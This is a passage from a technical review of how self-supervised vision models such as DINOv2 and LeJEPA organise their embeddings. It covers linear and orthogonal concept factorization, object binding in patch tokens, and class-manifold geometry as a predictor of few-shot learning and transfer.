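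The four animals show how this could work. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) singles out one cat. Multiplying it by Ā replaces each node's value with a weighted average over the nodes linked to it, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05). Subtracting the mean, 0.25, gives (0.20, 0.20, −0.20, −0.20), which separates the classes. Without this subtraction, repeated multiplication leads to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the same output for every image. A student that learns to match the teacher's output for another view does something like the averaging step, but the correspondence is loose because the student can only approximate the average and DINO compares proportions over prototypes.

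Dai and colleagues also prove that a linear probe can predict any label from a representation containing all the eigenvectors, provided that the label depends only on information that also links the views. This excludes labels that augmentation erases, so if training changes colours at random, the theorem gives no reason to expect a probe for colour to work. The theorem also requires the full set of eigenvectors, which may be infinite, while DINOv2 Base has 768 dimensions.

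*PEIRA* (Arbel, Terver and Ponce, 2026) analyses the dynamics of self-distillation, the student–teacher approach, in more detail. Earlier proofs mostly required linear networks, but this one allows almost any encoder, provided that a linear predictor maps one view's representation to the other's. The outcomes that survive small disturbances consist of the functions most strongly correlated between the two views. A function with correlation c can survive only if c² ≥ 4λ, where λ is the regularisation strength. In the example, the function that distinguishes cats from dogs has a correlation of 0.82, the same as its eigenvalue. With λ = 0.1, this is high enough, but a correlation of 0.5 would be too low.

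Total collapse, where every output is zero, is also a stable outcome in this analysis, so the dynamics alone do not guarantee useful features. DINO has no linear predictor and relies on prototypes and a balancing step to prevent collapse. Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, analyse this step by treating the prototypes as clusters and requiring the teacher to use all of them about equally. The solution is to divide the teacher's proportion for each prototype, for a given image, by how often the teacher uses that prototype overall. If the proportions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the overall frequencies are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), division and rescaling give (0.33, 0.50, 0.17), which moves the image towards a less-used cluster. They show that centring, the simpler correction in the original DINO, approximates this rule.

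Centring alone would push the teacher to spread probability equally across the prototypes for every image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) describes how DINO counteracts this by sharpening the teacher's output, which favours a single prototype for each image. Balanced, confident clusters need not match meaningful categories, since assigning each photograph to a prototype at random would also produce them. As in contrastive learning, any match has to come from the architecture and the overlap between views.

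*A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) connects masked prediction, DINOv2's other training task, to the same theory. Hiding patches implicitly aligns pairs of inputs, as augmentation does, which gives a bound on the error of a linear classifier. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) describes a case where masking finds structure that ordinary reconstruction misses. The data contain one hidden direction plus noise that is much stronger in some coordinates than in others. Principal component analysis follows the largest variance and so fits the noise. A linear masked autoencoder, which predicts masked coordinates from visible ones, recovers the hidden direction if it has enough data. This makes sense because independent noise in one coordinate cannot be predicted from the others.

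These results help to explain why predicting hidden content can favour shared structure over local noise. However, the proofs do not apply directly to DINOv2, because it predicts a teacher's prototype proportions rather than the missing pixels. The classification bounds also concern one label per image, so they do little to explain why a probe on patch tokens can outline objects or estimate depth. Masked prediction did, however, help segmentation most when Oquab and colleagues tested its effect.

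### The case for an isotropic Gaussian

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that if nobody knows which tasks a model will face, its embeddings (the vectors it outputs for whole images) should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same variance in every direction.

For linear probes, the argument requires only equal variances. Two sets of embeddings can contain the same information and have the same total variance of 2, with variances of 1 and 1 in the first set and 1.9 and 0.1 in the second. When a probe learns from noisy labels, the uncertainty of its weights is proportional to the sum of the inverse variances, which is 2 for the first set and 10.5 for the second.

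Equal variances also reduce the worst-case bias of a probe with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.1, the probe recovers s/(s + 0.1) of the correct weight in a direction with variance s. This is 91% in both directions for the first set, and 95% and 50% for the second. The uneven set is better for a task that depends only on its higher-variance direction. Balestriero and LeCun's lemma guarantees that uneven embeddings give the probe more bias on at least one task, but not on most tasks.

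The argument for a Gaussian shape is based on nonlinear probes that average the labels of nearby examples. If the embeddings are denser on one side of a point than the other, the average is biased towards the denser side. Under some smoothness conditions, the isotropic Gaussian minimises this bias among distributions with the same total variance.

The result also assumes that the tasks favour no particular direction. *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) derives different targets from different assumptions about tasks, and *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) shows that when the task structure is known, unequal variances are generally best. Natural tasks probably have structure, since people are more likely to ask for the animal in a photograph than for an arbitrary mixture of its features.

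LeJEPA's loss has two parts. One pulls views of the same image together. The other, a regulariser called SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto random directions and penalises any difference between each projection and a standard normal distribution. This prevents collapse without a teacher, prototypes or centring. Even if this is the right target for the embeddings, it cannot explain why classes are separable, because shuffling the embeddings among the images would leave their distribution unchanged and destroy every class. The information about classes must therefore come from the part of the loss that pulls views together.

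A large vision transformer trained with LeJEPA on ImageNet reached 79% accuracy with a linear probe. DINOv2 reached 87.3%, but it learned from about a hundred times as many images. On Galaxy10, a collection of galaxy images, small models trained with LeJEPA on that collection alone outperformed DINOv2 and DINOv3 models trained on everyday photographs. LeJEPA's training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with probe accuracy, and nearly 0.99 after adjustment for the weight on SIGReg. These results show that the method works, but none of them isolates the effect of a Gaussian distribution, and the Galaxy10 comparison mainly tests the benefit of training on relevant images.

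Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested that effect and found that LeJEPA's embeddings are not isotropic. SIGReg can miss large departures from its target. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings that occupied only 32 of 64 dimensions and optimised them to minimise SIGReg. Its statistical test accepted 90% of the batches as Gaussian. Using more random directions did not help, though larger batches did.

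They also found a conflict between the two parts of the loss. In a Gaussian cloud, a vector's length is independent of its direction. But the part of the loss that pulls views together is smaller when images whose views disagree have short vectors. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. This part of the loss is the sum of squared length times disagreement, which is 0.8 if the second image gets the shorter vector and 1.7 if it gets the longer one. Ambiguous images tend to lie between classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

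Das and Chaudhari then trained models on 100 ImageNet classes with three regularisers. Probe accuracy was 78.9% with SIGReg, 80.0% with a version that enforced the Gaussian more strictly, and 81.0% with one that allowed embedding length to depend on direction. On the full ImageNet, their final method, PolarReg, matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and ended 1.8 points higher. Spreading embeddings out therefore seems useful, but the best results came from dropping part of the Gaussian target. Linear probes also work well on DINOv2, even though its unevenly spread dictionary atoms suggest that it is far from isotropic.

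## Recognising new combinations: linear and orthogonal concept factors

Overlapping views and spread-out embeddings help to explain why a probe can separate classes it has examples of, but not why a colour probe trained on red cars and blue birds should recognise a blue car. More data may not cover every combination, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any collection of photographs. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) counted how often nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. Many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", were rare or absent.

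Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, assumed that linear probes recognise unseen combinations of concepts and asked how the embeddings must then be arranged. They concluded that each embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changes in different concepts must move the embedding in orthogonal directions.

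### A concept space and three requirements

In this theory, a concept is a property such as colour, and red and blue are two of its values. (In a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, red and blue would usually be separate atoms.) With k concepts of n values each, the concept space is the grid of all nᵏ combinations, so three colours and three shapes give nine. A frozen encoder turns an image of each combination c into an embedding z_c. One linear probe per concept then trains on some of the combinations, and a rule specifies which training sets are allowed. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

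- Divisibility: for every combination in the grid, there must be a region of the embedding space where the probes together predict that combination.
- Transferability: probes trained on any allowed set must classify every combination in the grid correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different allowed sets must give the same probabilities for every image.

Transferability implies divisibility, which is listed separately because it determines how many dimensions the space needs. Stability requires more than correct answers. If one probe assigns a 99% probability to "cat" for an image of a cat and a retrained probe assigns 60%, both classify the image correctly, but they violate stability because their probabilities differ.

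### The theorem

Suppose that every concept has two values and that gradient descent trains the probes with the cross-entropy loss. If all three requirements hold, then there are vectors u such that

z_c = u₁,c₁ + u₂,c₂ + … + u_k,c_k,

where uᵢ,cᵢ is the vector for the value that concept i takes in c. Also, for any two different concepts i and j,

(uᵢ,₁ − uᵢ,₀) · (uⱼ,₁ − uⱼ,₀) = 0.

The first equation is linear factorization, which means that changing red to blue moves the embedding by the same vector whatever the shape. The second equation makes the vector for a change of colour perpendicular to the vector for a change of shape. Neither equation restricts the angle between the vectors for red and blue.

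The theorem covers two rules for choosing training sets. The first allows any set with one more combination than half the grid. The second allows any set made up of an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts (k = 10), the grid has 1,024 combinations, of which the first rule requires 513 and the second requires 11.

With two concepts, both rules allow any three of the four combinations. Suppose the embeddings form a rectangle, with a red square at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0), a red circle at (0, 1) and a blue circle at (2, 1). On separable data like this, gradient descent approaches the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on each side. Whichever three points we train on, the boundary for colour is x = 1 and the boundary for shape is y = 0.5, so the missing point always falls on the correct side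 of both.

Now move the circles one unit to the right, so that the embeddings are (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). A change of colour still adds (2, 0), and a change of shape always adds (1, 1), so linear factorization holds. But the dot product of the two moves is 2, so they are not perpendicular. The colour boundary now depends on which point is missing:

| Missing from training | Colour boundary | Result for the missing point |
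|---|---|---|
| Red square (0, 0) | x − y = 1 | correct |
| Blue square (2, 0) | x = 2 | lies on the boundary |
| Red circle (1, 1) | x = 1 | lies on the boundary |
| Blue circle (3, 1) | x − y = 1 | correct |

The shape probe does worse. Trained without the blue square, it learns the boundary x + y = 1, which misclassifies the blue square as a circle. The three training points are enough to avoid this error, since (0, 0) + (3, 1) − (1, 1) gives the missing point exactly. A method designed for embeddings that are sums could use this calculation, but max-margin training does not.

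### Why the requirements force this geometry

The proof uses training sets in which only one combination has a particular value, say blue. That combination's embedding is the only example on its side of the max-margin boundary, so it lies exactly on the margin. Changing the anchor makes a different embedding the only example on its side. Stability requires the colour probe to be the same for all these training sets, so every embedding in the grid must lie on one of the two margins. The probe's score therefore depends on colour alone.

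The weights w of a max-margin probe are parallel to the shortest line between the two sides. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must join two combinations that differ only in colour. If either end were an average over several shapes, the shape scores at the two ends could not match as stability requires. So every change of colour moves the embedding by the same vector, 2w/‖w‖², which gives linear factorization. A change of shape does not affect the colour score, so it must be perpendicular to the colour probe's weights, and hence to the vector for a colour change.

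They also prove the converse for binary concepts, using Pythagoras' theorem. If the moves are perpendicular, the squared distance between any average of red embeddings and any average of blue ones equals the squared length of the colour move plus a term for differences in the other concepts. That term is zero for a pair that differs only in colour. A training set that contains, for each concept, a pair differing only in that concept therefore yields the same boundaries as the full grid. For each concept, the grid divides into 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs, so any set with more than half the grid must contain at least one complete pair.

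### How many dimensions are needed

Divisibility alone requires the embedding dimension d to be at least k, the number of concepts. If each concept has two values, its probe divides the space with one flat boundary, and the k boundaries must create at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination of values. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three binary concepts have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. The same argument works for any k greater than d.

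The number of values per concept does not affect the bound. For example, twenty sizes could lie at positions 1 to 20 on a single line. If the probe's score for size j at position x is 2jx − j², the nearest size always has the highest score. At x = 3, the scores for sizes 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8.

This is the smallest number of dimensions that can work, and training may need more. When Uselis and colleagues optimised embeddings and probes together, ordinary cross-entropy reached 99% accuracy with close to k dimensions. A loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question, as SigLIP's does for image–text pairs, needed about 2k dimensions.

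### How much depends on exact stability

The theorem relies heavily on stability, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealization. Suppose the circles move 0.2 units to the right, so the embeddings are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0.2, 1) and (2.2, 1). The moves are no longer perpendicular, but probes trained on any three points still classify the fourth correctly for both concepts. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary is x = 1.2 when the blue square is left out of training and x = 1 when the red circle is left out. Similarly, nudging one corner of the rectangle would break linear factorization without changing any prediction.

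The theorem shows that concept factors must be linear and orthogonal if retraining must not change the probes at all, but neither property is strictly necessary for recognising new combinations. As a related warning about weaker assumptions, the paper constructs embeddings that linear probes classify perfectly but whose factorization R² is as low as 0.32. A version of the theorem for approximate stability would be more useful, since it could specify how far from linear and orthogonal a model's factors can be before the model makes mistakes.

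Exact agreement is also hard to define for this kind of training because, on separable data, the weights keep growing and the probabilities approach 0 or 1. The proof therefore compares max-margin probes at a fixed scale instead of probabilities at the end of training.

When concepts have more than two values, embeddings that are sums of concept vectors still contain enough information to reconstruct the missing combinations. In the 2025 study, Uselis and colleagues proved that two training combinations per value can be enough if the concept vectors are as independent of each other as possible. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. However, standard training may not find the right probes, as the skewed example showed, so the restriction to two values still limits what can be concluded about real models.

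### How closely trained models fit

Uselis and colleagues tested 28 frozen models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They used three image collections that contain every combination of their concepts: computer-generated animals in 64 settings, simple coloured shapes, and photographs of objects on a robot arm. Because the combinations are balanced, the vector for red can be estimated by averaging the embeddings of all red images and subtracting the overall mean. The sum of the estimated vectors for an image's concept values is its predicted embedding, and R² measures how much of the variance in the embeddings these predictions explain.

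Before computing the score, the researchers kept only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, so that unrelated information in the embeddings would not lower the score. They then whitened the embeddings, rescaling them so that every direction has equal variance, because otherwise a good fit for one dominant concept can hide poor fits for the others. In a constructed example where the embeddings contained no information about the second of two concepts, R² was 0.99 before whitening and 0.56 after. Even a whitened score of about 0.5 can therefore mean that some directions fit well and others not at all.

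Trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline. The ranges overlap because the baseline varies between collections, but every model scored above it. The unexplained variance was spread over many directions, so one or two missing concepts would not account for it.

The average absolute cosine between the centred vectors of different concepts, used to test orthogonality, was 0.09 to 0.12 for trained models and 0.32 for an untrained encoder. The trained models were therefore much closer to orthogonal than the untrained one, but not as close as random directions in 768 dimensions, which would average about 0.03.

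The average absolute cosine between values of the same concept was 0.53 to 0.55, but centring alone can produce high averages when a concept has only two or three values, as several in these collections do. Centred vectors sum to zero, so the two values of a binary concept always point in opposite directions and have an absolute cosine of 1, and three evenly spaced values have an average of 0.5. The contrast between same-type and mixed pairs was much smaller in another test, which used 80 nouns and 80 adjectives. For one CLIP model, the averages were 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between a noun and an adjective.

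Most concepts that vary by degree needed few dimensions. A single direction captured at least 95% of the variation in size among the coloured shapes, and orientation followed a gentle curve in a plane. This broadly matches the low-dimensional blocks that block-sparse featurizers find, although concepts with unordered values, such as the kind of animal, needed more dimensions.

### What the correlation with accuracy leaves open

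Models with a higher factorization R² were better at recognising new combinations. The researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each collection and tested them on combinations left out of training. The untrained encoder had the lowest R² and the lowest accuracy. The relation held when the training share varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where most models had near-perfect accuracy.

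This does not show that linear factorization causes the better accuracy. The models also differ in size, training images and training objective, and a stronger model might score higher on both measures for reasons largely unrelated to additivity. The two measures are not fully independent, because the R² calculation uses the directions of the trained probes. For the same frozen embeddings, R² rose as the probes were trained on more combinations, so a poorly trained probe could lower both scores even if the embeddings were the same.

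Stronger evidence would come from changing one model's geometry while keeping the rest of it fixed. Uselis and colleagues (2025) come closest, having trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on different selections of combinations. Their experiments also test the theorem's assumption of a fixed encoder, because the encoder learns from the same limited combinations as the classifier. The table summarises the results, where "decodable" is the accuracy of a new linear probe trained on all combinations.

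| Share of combinations in training | Decodable | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | below 80% | about chance | concepts entangled |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% | partly linear |
| Above 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 |

In the middle row, the features contain everything needed to identify each concept, but the classifier still makes many errors on unseen combinations. Four times as many images of the same combinations did little to help, and accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones.

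These experiments show that varied training data can produce both the geometry and the better generalisation, but they don't separate the effect of the geometry from other effects of varied data. The accuracy figures are also biased upward, because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best checkpoint. For a pretrained model, the main implication is that its geometry depends on which concepts appeared together in its training images. A theorem about retraining probes on a fixed encoder cannot cover this dependence.

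The results for pretrained models also varied by concept, which a single R² per model does not show. With vectors estimated from only two combinations per value, the large CLIP model did best on colour, and the large DINOv2 model did best on shape, size and orientation.

### Orthogonal factors and coherent dictionaries

The theorem requires orthogonality only between different concepts. White and black shirts, or left and right, are values of the same concept, and the centred vectors for two such values must be opposites. The dictionary that Fel and colleagues extracted from DINOv2 is more coherent than a set of random directions and contains almost exactly opposite atoms for such values. We would expect these pairs if the theorem's geometry held, even though they are not orthogonal.

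*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) also reports that, in three datasets, vectors for values of different attributes, which can be combined in one object, were roughly orthogonal, while vectors for values of the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not.

This may also explain why the atoms that matter for one task tend to be similar to each other. Atoms for the edges of limbs, rooflines and sea urchin spines could be alternative values of a concept such as "type of boundary". But some of those atoms may also occur together and vary independently, in which case the theorem would require them to be orthogonal.

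A shared offset can also make atoms coherent. Suppose red and blue lie at (5, 1, 0) and (5, −1, 0), and square and circle at (5, 0, 1) and (5, 0, −1). The difference between red and blue is perpendicular to the difference between square and circle, yet the cosine between "red" and "square" is 0.96 because both have 5 as their first coordinate. The theorem is about these differences, but coherence is computed from the vectors themselves.

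The dictionary's 32,000 atoms are also compatible with the theorem, even though a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 perpendicular directions. The theorem applies to concepts that can vary in every combination. Only about eight atoms are active in any one token, so many atoms may be alternatives that never have to be combined. The theorem doesn't predict this sparsity, so it supports only part of the linear representation hypothesis. It also doesn't rule out the Minkowski hypothesis, because a sum with one vector per concept has the same form as a sum with one archetype from each tile.

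So the two sets of findings are compatible, but this is only weak support. A direct test would group the atoms by concept, using labels that do not depend on the atoms' directions, and then compare cosines within and between groups. It would also need to use the same kind of vector for the dictionary and the factorization tests, because the dictionary describes individual tokens, while the factorization tests used one embedding per image.

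### Which attribute belongs to which object

A list of concept values is enough to describe an image of one object, but not a scene with several. A red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. If an embedding is just the sum of the vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere, the two scenes have identical embeddings. Linking each attribute to the right object is called binding, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their concept space does not capture it.

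Multiplication can distinguish the two scenes. Suppose each value is a single number, with red as 2, blue as 1, cube as 4 and sphere as 1. Adding them gives 8 for both scenes. Multiplying colour by shape for each object and then adding the results gives 9 for the first scene and 6 for the second. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that a probe based on multiplication recognised unseen objects in the embeddings of small encoders trained from scratch, but failed on CLIP and DINOv2. Their embeddings may still contain the links between attributes and objects in a more complicated form.

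Individual patch tokens contain clearer evidence of binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be 72.6% accurate. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 90.2 |
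| DINOv2 Base | 87.5 |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 |
| CLIP | 82.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, trained to reconstruct hidden pixels | 76.3 |

The weak result for the masked autoencoder suggests that the ability comes from the training objective and not simply from the architecture. The best probe was quadratic, meaning it multiplied coordinates of one token by coordinates of the other. A linear probe on the pair did worse, as expected for a property that depends on products of coordinates. The quadratic probe also did better than one that first assigned each patch to an object type, so the signal contains more than object categories.

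In a test image with three red cars, two of them identical, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but its later layers increasingly grouped them together. Position information also fades there, and Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to separate similar objects and then discards it. If so, binding may be harder to detect in the final embedding than in earlier layers.

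Li and colleagues also took the part of each token that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of an image, at layer 18 of 24. The overlap score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.62 to 0.67. This suggests that the network uses that part of the token, but shuffling also disrupts anything else encoded there. They do not claim to have shown that binding improves performance.

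Accuracy also depends on the distance between patches, which the headline figure does not show. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. For large objects in DINOv3, the probe gave "same object" an average probability of 0.74 when the patches were less than three patches apart, but 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 apart. The decline was similar for objects of different sizes and also appeared in CLIP. Some of it is unsurprising, since nearby patches usually look alike.

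Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate two objects of the same class than two of different classes. A classifier based only on the similarity between patches showed about half that gap. The binding signal therefore seems to combine local grouping with information about an object's class. Such a signal would often be enough to separate a cube from a sphere, but it is less reliable for two similar birds of different colours, where tracking which attributes belong to which object matters most.

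## Measures of class geometry that predict transfer and failure

Linear factorization concerns the average position of each combination of concepts. Whether a probe can recognise a class also depends on how individual images scatter around such averages. A class manifold is the cloud of activations that all images of one class produce. (It need not be a smooth curve or surface, as the word "manifold" might suggest.) Its centre is the average activation, and its squared radius R² is the average squared distance from the centre. Most studies measure its dimension with the participation ratio,

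D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the cloud's perpendicular axes. Variances of 4, 2 and 2 give 64/24, or about 2.7, and three equal variances give exactly 3. Researchers usually divide the distance between two centres by the radius, because rescaling every activation changes neither this ratio nor how well the classes separate.

Some studies link good generalisation to low dimension and others to high dimension. To reconcile these findings, we need to know which point cloud each study measured and what task it tested.

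### How many classes a flat boundary can separate

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, asked how many class manifolds fit into a space before a linear classifier can no longer separate them. Suppose we label each of P classes plus or minus at random and look for a flat boundary through the origin with all the plus classes on one side and all the minus classes on the other. When the number of dimensions N is large, such a boundary almost always exists if P/N is below a critical value, called the manifold capacity, and almost never exists above it.

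If every class is a single point, the capacity is 2, so 768 dimensions have room for 1,536 classes. At the other extreme, every class extends without limit along D directions. The probe's weights must then be perpendicular to all of these directions, because the score would otherwise change sign somewhere within a class. That uses up P·D dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate the centres. The centres behave like points, so the limit is P = 2(N − PD), which gives

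P/N = 1/(D + ½).

A 768-dimensional space has room for only 73 classes when D = 10. Real classes have a limited size, so their capacity lies between these extremes. To calculate it, the theory uses anchor points, which are the points in each cloud, or in the region it spans, that fix the boundary's position. The anchor points change with each labelling of the classes, and their spread defines the effective radius and dimension.

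Capacity accounts for arbitrary groupings of classes, such as rabbits and gas pumps against foxes and arches, so it suits a model whose future tasks are unknown. Most probes separate one class from the rest, which is easier. Chung and colleagues show that labels this unbalanced can greatly raise capacity, but only if the clouds are small.

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) applied the theory to AlexNet, an early image classifier, using 50 ImageNet classes at a time. The effective dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from about 1.4 to 0.8 times the typical distance between centres. The centres also became less correlated, and capacity rose. An untrained network showed little of this improvement, and shuffling the images among the classes removed it,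 so the improvement reflects structure that training built around the real classes.

### Learning a class from a few examples

Capacity assumes that the classifier has access to the whole of every cloud. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied what happens when it sees only a few images. Their prototype learner averages the activations of m examples of class a, does the same for class b, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. The predicted error on images of class a is the area of a standard normal curve beyond a signal-to-noise ratio. An SNR of 1 means an error of 16%, and an SNR of 2 means 2.3%. The main terms of the ratio are

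SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(mD_a) + V_b/m + V_a].

- S is the signal, the squared distance between the centres divided by R_a².
- R_b²/R_a² − 1 is a bias, which is negative if class a is the more spread out of the two.
- D_a is the dimension of class a.
- V_a and V_b are the signal–noise overlaps. Each equals S times the share of that class's variance that lies along the line between the centres.

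Suppose the two classes have equal radii, S is 0.5, and 2% of each class's variance lies along the line between the centres, so both overlaps are 0.01. With one example per class and a dimension of 35, the SNR is 0.25/√(0.029 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 1.13, and the error is 13%. Changing only the dimension and the number of examples gives these errors:

| Examples per class | Error with D = 10 (%) | Error with D = 35 (%) |
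|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 13 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With only one example per class, a test image can by chance be unusually far from the example of its own class. Higher dimension makes this less likely because spreading the same variance over more directions averages out the chance variation in distance. Averaging more examples has the same effect, so the advantage of higher dimension disappears as the number of examples, m, grows.

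The bias explains why a learner can make more errors on one class than on the other. If R_b² is 0.6 times R_a² in the one-example case, the bias of −0.4 cancels most of the signal, and the learner assigns many images of the wider class to the tighter one. In one test on photographs of two kinds of flower, accuracy was 87% for prairie gentians and only 44% for plumbago.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the formula on ResNet50, trained to recognise 1,000 ImageNet classes, by having it distinguish every pair of 1,000 other classes. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one example per class and 98.6% with five, compared with roughly 50–65% for raw pixels or an untrained network. The formula closely predicted the errors for individual pairs. Networks trained without labels or on captions had similar geometry, although the study predates DINOv2.

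The theory applies better to learning from a few examples than to the benchmarks described earlier, where linear probes train on thousands of images. Even with unlimited data, V_a still lowers the prototype learner's accuracy, because the learner's boundary is always perpendicular to the line between the class averages. A trained probe can tilt its boundary to avoid the directions in which a class varies most.

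The same accuracy can also come from different geometry. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that differences in accuracy between regions of the human visual cortex mainly follow the distance between the manifolds' centres, while differences across most layers of artificial networks mainly follow the manifolds' dimension.

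### Predicting transfer from familiar classes

If class geometry affects how easily a model learns new classes, measuring it on familiar ones might show in advance which models will transfer badly. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested this with measures derived from capacity. They ask how many random dimensions a classifier needs to separate the P classes at least half the time. The answer is

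N_crit = P · D / [Ψ(1 + 1/R²)],

where D and R are the effective dimension and radius, based on anchor points. Ψ, the "utility", lies between 0 and 1. It is low if a network compresses the variation within its classes without a matching gain in separability. For 100 classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, the classifier needs 556 dimensions. Halving D halves this to 278, so for the familiar classes themselves, lower dimension is better.

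The pattern was the opposite for new classes. Chou and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. All reached at least 99% training accuracy and 88–95% test accuracy. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks whose CIFAR-10 classes had lower dimension and utility did worse on the new classes, and these measures predicted the results better than CIFAR-10 accuracy did.

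Their explanation is that a network can specialise too much. A classifier that only has to distinguish rabbits from foxes can discard differences in fur that a later probe would need to tell breeds apart. More dimensions do not always help, because untrained networks have very high class dimension and generalise poorly. The comparison therefore applies only to models that already do about equally well on familiar classes.

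They also tried the measures on 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each available with an older set of weights and a newer set with higher ImageNet accuracy. For one RegNet model, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2, and a probe's accuracy at naming aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%.

When dimension and utility gave the same prediction about which set of weights would transfer better, it was correct in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%) across nine image collections. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was correct 37% of the time over all 20 architectures, but this is a weak baseline because the older weights usually transferred better. Always choosing the older weights would have been correct in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The measures gave a different prediction from this rule for only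 one architecture, a WideResNet, where they predicted that the newer weights would transfer better and were correct on eight of the nine collections.

The predictions also failed on the two largest vision transformers, where one of nine was correct for ViT-H/14 and four of nine for ViT-L/16. These models are closer in design to DINOv2 than are the convolutional networks on which the method worked well. The controlled CIFAR-10 experiments are therefore better evidence for the link than the PyTorch comparison.

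Both experiments concern new tasks, since each probe learned from examples of the new classes. When the classes stayed the same but the images were noisy, pixelated or otherwise corrupted, ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best, so class dimension is not a general predictor of failure on shifted data.

### The dimension of the whole representation

The participation ratio can also describe all images together, without dividing them into classes. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated it for 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Compression is the logarithm of the last layer's dimension divided by the first layer's, so a network that goes from 100 dimensions to 10 scores −2.3. The table shows correlations with ImageNet accuracy:

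| Measure | Correlation | After controlling for model size |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (negative means fewer dimensions at the end) | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Dimension of the last layer | +0.50 | +0.67 |

More accurate networks therefore reduce dimension by a larger factor but still end with more dimensions, which is possible if they also start with more. The larger reduction may then reflect the first layer, whose design differs widely between architectures, as much as what the network discards. The correlations are also with accuracy on ImageNet, which the networks were trained on, so they are not evidence about transfer to new classes.

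An encoder with high overall dimension can still do poorly on some tasks. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, gave 26 encoders a binding task with simple shapes. Each encoder had to match an arrangement, such as a circle to the left of a square, to the same arrangement in different colours. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the participation ratio (0.10), which measures overall dimension, and with a measure of how evenly variance is spread (0.11). DINOv2 Base had the second-highest participation ratio but matched only 30.2% of arrangements correctly.

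The number of independent directions in which the output moves when the image changes slightly was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. This number depends on how the encoder responds to a change, which activations from unrelated photographs do not show.

Some geometric measures are unrelated to what a full linear probe can do. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) split each model's coordinates into random halves and compared how the two halves ranked the distances between images. DINOv2 transfers well, but its agreement score was in the bottom quarter of 170 vision models on five of six datasets. Rotating one stable representation lowered its score from 0.90 to nearly zero. Rotation does not change what a linear probe can do, so a low score does not mean that the representation as a whole is poor. The measure is still relevant to people who analyse selected neurons.

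### Intrinsic dimension and symmetry

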